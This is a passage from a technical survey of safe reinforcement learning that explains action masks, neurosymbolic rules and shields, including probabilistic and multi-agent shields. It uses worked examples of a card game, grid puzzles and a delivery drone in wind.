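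*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared masking with other ways of correcting unsafe actions on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, using five RL algorithms and ten runs of each. On average, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward than masking did, and both methods prevented every violation. But most of these algorithms chose from a continuous range of actions, so the mask had to approximate the safe ones by a box centred on the full range, which can exclude safe actions. The study found masking easy to use and effective when an agent chooses from a list, as in the card game.

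### A puzzle in which hiding worked best

Spieker's second game takes place on a random grid of 32 by 32 tiles, divided into four rooms. The agent has to collect 16 items (a key and a circle in each of eight colours) and then find the exit. It can move forward, turn left or right, or pick up an item in front of it. It sees only 7 by 7 tiles at a time but also receives a list of the items it already has.

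Each new item adds 1/16 of a point. A duplicate subtracts a whole point and ends the game. The exit is worth between 0.2 and 1 point, depending on how many of the 8,192 available steps the agent has used. These rewards penalise trial and error. For an agent that cannot yet recognise duplicates, picking up an item raises the score on average only if the chance of a duplicate is below 1 in 17. This may be why the agent without constraints scored only about 0.2 points, the minimum value of the exit, and showed no sign of learning to collect items.

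All three constraint models helped. The observation mask showed duplicates to the network as walls. Action replacement turned the agent right whenever it was about to step onto a duplicate. The action mask made the agent pick up any new item directly in front of it and otherwise allowed only movement, so the network only had to learn where to go.

The action mask raised scores fastest at first, but the observation mask was ahead by the end of training, with action replacement third. Spieker suggests that agents with the observation mask started more slowly because they first had to learn that they can't walk through walls. The action mask takes effect only when the agent is next to an item, and by then the agent may have crossed a room to reach a duplicate. The observation mask makes the duplicate look like a wall, so the agent has no reason to go there.

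The two games suggest applying a rule as early as the agent can use it. The agent's actions don't change whether an item is a duplicate, so this information helps many steps in advance. A card's validity depends on the pile, so that rule is most useful when the agent chooses a card and a pile together.

Disguising duplicates was the most successful method on the grid but also the least safe. An agent can still collect a disguised duplicate because nothing checks its actions. Masking the pickup action as well would prevent this, but Spieker tested the methods only separately.

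### The missing solver

Neither experiment includes an agent that plays by the constraints alone. One would have been easy to add to the card game, because the heuristic that replaces invalid moves can choose every move. Comparing the trained agent's score with the heuristic's, and with that of a player who makes random valid moves, would show how much the training contributed.

A solver that plans the whole card game would be harder to build. Ku and Rudoy prove in *Complexity of Benndorf's "The Game"* that if the deck order is known and the hand size and number of piles are fixed, a program can decide in polynomial time whether the player can win. But the number of states grows as n^(h+k+1) for n cards, h cards in the hand and k piles. For Spieker's version that is 98¹³, or about 8 × 10²⁵. A real player also does not know the order of the deck.

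Spieker's constraints check only the current move, whereas a shield looks ahead. In the sample hand, the mask allows 90 on the pile that shows 60, although this skips every number from 61 to 89. The evidence for safer behaviour is indirect, because Spieker infers it from higher rewards and does not count violations. Spieker warns that running a constraint model at every step could slow training, but does not measure by how much.

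### Rules carried over from smaller problems

Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that reasoning about rules added 1.3 to 5 per cent to training time. Their main test was DoorKey, a grid on which the agent has to find the key that matches a door, unlock the door and reach a goal. The rules came from a 5-by-5 grid with a single key. One is a recommendation to pick up a key if it matches the door and the agent is carrying nothing. The researchers used these rules to train agents on larger grids with more keys.

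The learner was a deep Q-network (DQN), which predicts the return of each action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction but sometimes explores at random. During exploration, an action recommended by the rules had a weight of 0.8 and any other action had a weight of 0.2. With five actions and one recommendation, these weights raise the recommended action's probability from 20 to 50 per cent. The program also increased the predicted returns of recommended actions, by an amount that shrank as training went on.

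On an 8-by-8 grid with two or four keys, the learner with rules earned, on average, more than twice the return of the same learner without them. Trusting the rules almost completely made the results worse, because rules from a simpler problem are not always right. On a 16-by-16 grid with four keys, every version did badly. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) reports close to the best possible return on a grid of the same size, also with four keys, after adding similar rules to PPO. The version that achieved this made the actions recommended by the rules more probable early in training. Another version, which put the rules into the training objective, did worse on that grid but earned the highest returns on two harder errands in a simulated office.

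Rules of this kind are only advice. They can shorten training, but an agent remains free to ignore them, so they guarantee nothing.

### The same rules during training and afterwards

*Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl, 2026) compared three ways of using the same strict rules for when an agent can pick up, drop or open something. The verifier corrects a finished policy by blocking any of these actions whose conditions are not met, and by carrying one out if it is the only one possible. The enforcer also applies the rules during training, so the policy learns only to move to the right places. The learner trains part of the network to imitate the rules and has no outside check.

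One test was a maze in which the agent had to take a key out of a box, unlock a door, drop the key to free its hands and pick up a ball. In the other, a robot arm had to lift a block to a target position. The arm eventually succeeded about 97 per cent of the time in every version, so the table shows how long each version took to reach that rate.

| Version | Success in the maze | Training steps for the arm | Can break a rule |
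|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 88.8% | about 250,000 | yes |
| Verifier | 90.0% | about 250,000 | no |
| Enforcer | 98.2% | about 100,000 | no |
| Learner | 93.8% | about 100,000 | yes |

The verifier is applied only after training, so it doesn't reduce the amount of training needed, and its gain in the maze is well within the variation between runs. The enforcer did best in the maze and was the most consistent. Its guarantee holds only if the rules are correct and the program identifies the situation correctly.

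Automatically carrying out a permitted action works when that action is nearly always the right one, such as grasping a block the arm has just reached. It would not work in the card game, where the sample hand has ten valid moves. On a third task, driving a simulated taxi through a New York street network, the verifier succeeded on 70.8 per cent of unfamiliar trips and the enforcer on 68.4 per cent. The learner succeeded on 64.0 per cent after six times as much training.

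### Learning symbols from images

A rule against repeating a digit works only if the program can identify the digits on the board. Spieker's agents received the card values and item types directly, and Oswald and colleagues wrote the conditions for their rules by hand. A robot with a camera receives only pixels, so it would have to identify the objects before it could apply such rules.

In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) train a network to supply the missing symbols. One of their tasks is Visual Sudoku, in which the digits are handwritten images and no digit may appear twice in a row or column. The 5-by-5 version has 125 possible moves and 125 statements that can be true or false, such as "the top-left cell contains a 1". The network is given no labels for the digits and learns only from whether each move led to a violation.

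The network estimates how probable each complete description of the board is. A logical circuit rules out impossible descriptions, such as one in which a cell contains both a 1 and a 2. The program then masks every move that the most probable description does not allow. PPO trains the policy at the same time. The table shows the percentage of episodes with at least one violation at the end of training, for three of the seven methods compared.

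| Task | PPO | Earlier method with learned masks | Neuro-symbolic masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100 | 18.3 | 4.3 |
| Ten queens on a chessboard | 100 | 98.2 | 1.5 |
| Visual Sudoku, 3 × 3 | 99.6 | 34.6 | 1.0 |
| Visual Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100 | 53.7 | 2.5 |

The new method also learned faster than the others, though Han and colleagues show this in learning curves and give no overall figure for the difference. It was faster partly because it learned about several moves from a single mistake. After training on one violation, it made four related moves less probable, while a method that penalized violations did so only for the move it had tried.

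Learned masks cannot guarantee that the rules are followed, as masks computed from the true symbols can, because the network sometimes misreads the board. Violations are most common early in training, when the network has barely learned to recognize the symbols. They are harmless in a puzzle but not on a physical machine. A constraint solver can place ten queens almost instantly, so these results do not show that learning is a good way to solve such puzzles.

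In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) also trained a network to recognise symbols without labelled images. Their agents received instructions as logical formulas, for example to visit an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order without touching lava. The only feedback was 1 point for completing the task and −1 for making it impossible. On a grid with a new layout in every game, the network learned to recognise the objects within a million frames, 5 per cent of a training run. On tasks with something to avoid, the average return was 0.990, compared with 0.992 for agents that received the true symbols.

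In a second environment, where agents moved freely among coloured zones, the network identified the zones with more than 95 per cent accuracy. But on tasks with a zone to avoid, the average return was close to zero, even for agents that received the true symbols. The formulas affected the agents' observations and rewards, but nothing stopped the agents from entering the forbidden zone.

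## A delivery drone kept safe by a shield

The masks in the card game and the grid puzzle check only the next move. A drone in gusty wind can get into trouble several moves before it hits anything, so a shield checks further ahead. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that must deliver a package without hitting a building. The city is a grid of cells, and a southwest wind can push the drone off course.

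### Trouble that starts three cells away

A small grid of this kind has columns 1 to 5 from west to east and rows A to E from south to north. A building fills column 5 from row A to row D, and everything beyond the grid is open air. The drone can fly one cell north (N) or one cell east (E), but on any move the wind may carry it diagonally to the northeast instead. For now, the model leaves out how often this happens and treats the wind as an opponent that always makes the worst choice for the drone.

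The program that computes the shield starts with a set of unsafe cells, here the four building cells. It then adds every cell where, whichever action the drone takes, the wind can push the drone into a cell already in the set. It repeats this step until there are no more cells to add.

The first round adds 4A, 4B and 4C to the set. From 4C, for example, flying east hits the building and flying north can end in 5D. Cell 4D stays out of the set because flying north leads to 4E or 5E, both clear of the building. The second round adds 3A and 3B, since every action there can lead to one of the cells just added. The third adds 2A. The fourth adds nothing, because a drone in 1A can still fly north to 1B or 2B. For each cell, the table shows either the actions the shield allows or the round in which the cell joined the set.

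| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | N, E | N, E | N, E | N, E | N, E |
| D | N, E | N, E | N, E | N | building |
| C | N, E | N, E | N | round 1 | building |
| B | N, E | N | round 2 | round 1 | building |
| A | N | round 3 | round 2 | round 1 | building |

The shield keeps the drone out of 2A. A mask that checked only for a collision on the next move would allow both actions there, even though a drone that keeps flying north from 2A can drift through 3B and 4C into the building at 5D. Every cell outside the dangerous set has at least one action that cannot lead into the set, so a drone that starts outside it and takes only allowed actions never crashes in the model. The time needed to compute the shield grows in proportion to the size of the model.

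### Wind with known odds

The crash from 2A needs three gusts in a row, yet the shield forbids it as strictly as flying straight into a wall. If that is too cautious, or if no action is completely safe, the modeller can include probabilities. Let x_h(s) be the lowest achievable probability of harm within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. For any other state, x_0(s) = 0 and

x_h(s) = min over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) × x_{h−1}(s′)

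where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the same kind of backward calculation that produced the aircraft table, with a probability of harm in place of a score. The shield allows action a in state s if the sum for that action is at most a threshold ε.

If the wind diverts one move in ten, flying north carries a risk of 0.1 from 4C, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 from 4B, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 from 3B, and 0.001 from 2A. With ε = 0.05 and a horizon of ten steps, the shield allows the drone to fly north from 2A and 3B. But one time in ten, the move from 3B ends in 4C, where even the safest action has a risk of 0.1, so the shield allows no action. The designer therefore has to provide a fallback for these states, such as landing or taking the safest action available.

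The horizon matters because small risks accumulate. A drone with a one-in-a-thousand risk of crashing on every move has a 2 per cent chance of crashing within 20 moves and a more than 99 per cent chance within 5,000. Without a horizon, a probabilistic shield would be almost as strict as an absolute one, so designers often set the horizon to the length of the mission or the battery life.

### Risks that add up

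A threshold for each action does not limit the risk of the whole flight. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a mission of four steps. At each step, action A is harmless and action B ends in harm one time in ten. The whole mission may carry a risk of at most 10 per cent, so the drone can take B only once. But the shield calculates each action's risk assuming that the drone will behave as safely as possible afterwards. B therefore has a risk of 0.1 at every step, and the shield always allows it. If the drone always takes B, its probability of coming to harm is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34, more than three times the limit.

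Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that even a shield that remembers the risks already taken can't solve the problem completely. In their counterexample, a coin toss sends the drone into the left or the right street. Each street has a safe route and one that always ends in a crash, and the mission's crash probability must not exceed 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal route in only one of the streets stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always crashes. When a drone in the left street heads for the fatal route, whether the shield should block it depends on what the drone would have done in the right street, which the shield never observes. Any shield must therefore block some acceptable policy or let an unacceptable one through.

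Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other street. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed no more than a shield that accepts no avoidable risk. An optimistic shield assumes the best, so it never blocks an acceptable policy but can let the total risk exceed the limit. In the four-step mission, which has no second street, the optimistic shield works perfectly and allows B only once.

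A third kind of shield has its permissions set in advance, for example by permitting the fatal route only on the left. Heck and colleagues build such shields step by step from records of what the agent tried to do, and add a permission only if the total risk stays within the limit. These shields were safe and much more permissive than the pessimistic shield, but building them can require many records. New permissions must also wait for the next episode, because adding them during a flight can push the total risk over the limit.

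In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead make the agent divide its remaining risk budget among the possible next states before each move. The average over those states must not exceed its current budget. In the street example, the agent could assign a budget of 1 to the left street and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. These budgets specify for the shield, before the agent moves, which street may be fatal.

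That paper mainly addresses models whose probabilities are unknown. If the wind diverts none of 100 test moves, the simplest estimate of the probability of a diversion is zero, and a shield computed from that estimate makes no allowance for the wind. A 95 per cent confidence interval, however, extends to 3.6 per cent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute such intervals for all the transitions and build the shield for the worst probabilities inside them. The mission stays within its risk limit if every interval contains the true value, which holds with a confidence chosen beforehand.

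In tests on three simulated tasks, each in two versions, these shields met the limit at every sample size where one could be built. With few samples they were very cautious, and sometimes the uncertainty was too large for any shield to exist. Shields computed from simple estimates earned good rewards but often exceeded the limit when samples were scarce. Although shields of this kind are a symbolic method, they still depend on data. The largest tests used 20,000 samples of every action in every state, which would mean 2.9 million trial moves for a drone with four actions on a grid of 36 cells.

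### What overruled actions do to learning

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield usually works as an action mask, so it needs a learning algorithm that supports masking, as versions of PPO and deep Q-learning do. A post-shield corrects the chosen action, as in Spieker's action replacement.

Post-shields therefore share the problem of rewards credited to the wrong action. According to Könighofer and colleagues, recording the action the drone actually took fixes this. The agent may also explore more slowly because the shield keeps changing its actions. To reduce this effect, the shield can substitute a similar action or the policy's second-ranked action. Any shield can also slow learning by keeping the agent out of situations where it would have learned about its task.

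Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse a further problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. It arises when actions are continuous and the shield replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose that the highest safe speed beside a building is 5 metres a second. If the policy selects 6, 8 or 12, the drone flies at 5 and earns the same reward. Because the rewards are equal, they give the policy no incentive to select a speed closer to 5. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. The penalties for 6, 8 and 12 would then be in the ratio 1 to 9 to 49, so any reduction towards 5 would lower the penalty.

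Markgraf and colleagues tested this on four simulated control tasks. With an algorithm whose policy chooses actions partly at random, the penalty greatly improved results for a pendulum and a quadrotor and slightly improved them for managing a building's energy. It slightly worsened results in a navigation task, where the best route passes close to obstacles, so steering the policy away from the boundary is less useful.

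They also tried treating the correction as part of the policy, so that training calculates how changing the requested action would change the corrected one. For the speeds above, the corrected action doesn't change, so the learner again gets no guidance. For policies without randomness, this version did clearly worse than the ordinary version on three of the four tasks. With suitable penalties it did as well or better, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

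### Two deliveries

Könighofer and colleagues tested pre-shields in two demonstrations, both with PPO. In the first, a drone had to deliver packages while avoiding buildings and a second drone. The shield's model assumed that the second drone was trying to cause a collision, so the safety guarantee held however that drone flew. Training lasted about 120,000 steps, and the results are averages over five runs. The shielded agent never collided, even at the start of training. It also learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, because the shield handled the hard part, which was avoiding the other drone. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward.

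In the second demonstration, one drone flew among buildings in wind that had a 5 per cent chance of pushing it off course, in a direction that depended on the cell. The shields looked 20 steps ahead, and training lasted about 400,000 steps.

| Shield | Route after training | Learning and reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | shortest and narrowest, close to the buildings | slower and lower than with ε = 0.03 or 0.05 |
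| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | fastest learning, highest reward |
| ε = 0 | long way round a building | lower final reward |

The number of crashes during training fell as ε fell. With some risk permitted, the shielded agent earned more reward than the unshielded agent because the unshielded agent had not found the best policy by the end of training. The shield cannot raise the best possible reward, since it only removes options. With ε = 0, it removed the good routes, and no amount of training could recover them.

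Software such as the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now automates much of this work. The tool calculates the risk of every action in every state of a model and passes the result to the learner as a mask. In one example, a slippery grid with lava, risk thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent determine how far the agent has to stay from the edge.

Running a shield can still take a lot of computation. For a grid, the program can store the allowed actions in a table, but continuous positions and speeds may require a new calculation for every decision. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured the slowdown in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using five policies that steer an agent past obstacles. The policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs on which each of them would fail. In longer tests without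 a shield, collision rates were 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. The shield reduced these to zero and overrode 5 to 11 per cent of the actions, but decisions took 31 to 40 times as long.

Most of that effort went into checking actions that were already safe. Corsi and colleagues therefore use a verifier before deployment to find regions of the input space where the policy is provably safe, and run the shield only outside those regions.

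### The smaller problem behind the shield

Computing the best delivery policy is much harder than computing the shield. Two drones on a grid of 36 cells have 36² = 1,296 possible combinations of positions. If one of them has 40 packages to deliver, the best policy also depends on which packages have already arrived, which multiplies the number of states by 2⁴⁰, to about 1.4 × 10¹⁵. Whether the drones can still avoid each other depends only on their positions, so the shield needs only the 1,296 combinations. Computing an absolute shield requires knowing which moves are possible, but not any rewards or probabilities, so the same shield works for every list of packages.

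The saving disappears if the rule depends on more facts about the drone's situation. If the drone must also never run out of power before reaching its destination, the model must include the battery level and the destination. With 100 battery levels and 36 destinations, it grows to 4.7 million states. Each additional drone multiplies the number of states, as additional carts did in the warehouse, and six drones on the simple grid are enough to reach the current limit of billions of states.

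### A crane missing from the model

A shield can't account for a crane that a builder put up after the modeller drew the map. Suppose the crane stands in cell 3D of the small grid. In 3C the shield allows only north, because flying east could end in a crash further on. North leads into the crane unless a gust carries the drone past it. If gusts divert one move in ten, the true risk of this move is 90 per cent, but a probabilistic shield would calculate it as zero. The shield even makes matters worse by blocking the other action, because any policy that reaches 3C must then fly towards the crane, including one with a camera that can see it.

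Adding the crane to the model and repeating the calculation increases the dangerous set from 6 cells to 11. The set now includes all of row A. It also includes 1B, because two gusts can carry the drone from there through 2C into the crane. No absolute shield exists any more for a drone that starts in 1A. The operator would have to accept some risk, move the starting point or give the drone another action, such as hovering.

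Faulty perception has similar effects even with a perfect map. If the drone is in 4C but its position estimate says 3C, the shield allows it to fly north, and a gust then carries it into the building. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a camera recognises an obstacle. There are also shields for situations that can only be partly observed. They allow an action only if it is safe in every situation that fits the observations, which makes them more cautious and harder to compute.

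### Longer actions and several agents

Two papers from 2026 extend shields to problems where the basic calculation is impractical. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look further ahead without a complete model of the environment. The agent chooses among options, which are short routines such as "go to the next junction on the left". A small set of rules estimates how safe each step is, for example by checking whether a pedestrian is in the next cell. An option's safety is the product of the estimates for its steps, averaged over the ways the option might unfold. If an option can unfold in only one way, with three steps of safety 0.99, 0.99 and 0.9, its safety is about 0.88.

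A network learns these values from experience. The program then multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the option's safety and rescales the results. If the policy gives two options equal probability and their safety values are 0.9 and 0.1, the program chooses the safer one nine times out of ten. It can still choose the less safe option, so this shield is much weaker than the one for the small grid.

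Ascari and colleagues tested the method on two simulated city maps where pedestrians blocked the shortest route during school hours. On the larger map, an agent that learned the safety values during training had 87 per cent fewer violations than the same agent without a shield. An agent given values learned beforehand had almost none. An agent whose shield checked single steps also had few violations there, but it never learned to reach the goal. On the smaller map, the agent involuntarily repeated its previous move 30 per cent of the time. Shielding whole options led to 75 per cent fewer violations than shielding single steps, or 98 per cent fewer with values learned beforehand.

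The paper's theorem shows that each option has a single correct safety value, which repeated calculation reaches in a limited number of rounds, provided that every option ends within a fixed number of steps. It doesn't show that the network has learned that value or that the agent will be safe. The calculation also treats the risks of individual steps as independent once the path is known. In the tests, the rules were correct, the sensors were free of noise and people had designed the options. The values must also be learned beforehand from experience, which on a real vehicle somebody would have to collect without the shield's protection.

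*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does give an absolute guarantee, for several agents that act without a central controller. Suppose two drones meet at a crossing. Each can wait or go, and the only unsafe outcome is both going at once. If each drone's shield has to allow for anything the other drone might do, both must wait. A contract solves this by limiting what the drones may do. If it requires the second drone to wait, the first drone's shield can let the first drone go.

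Before training, a program searches through sets of promises, called contracts. It approves a contract only if the promises together imply the shared safety rule and the agents can always keep them. During training, another program tries the approved contracts and increasingly uses those that have recently earned the team the most reward. In the largest tests, the search considered up to 12,001 contracts and approved up to 390. In three of the six test environments, no set of independent shields could enforce the chosen rule. Where independent shields worked, agents earned more reward with contracts than with the shields, approaching that of a shielded learner with central control.

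The proof covers every episode, including those early in training. It requires a finite model that includes every possible outcome relevant to safety, and each agent must be able to work out its own mask from what it observes. Contracts may change only between episodes. Nothing guarantees that the search finds the best contract or that training settles on it.

Every agent must also follow its mask. In one test environment, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third passes through, and they must stay there until the third reaches the goal. If a fault made one of them leave early, the third could be trapped behind a closed door even though its own shield had worked correctly.
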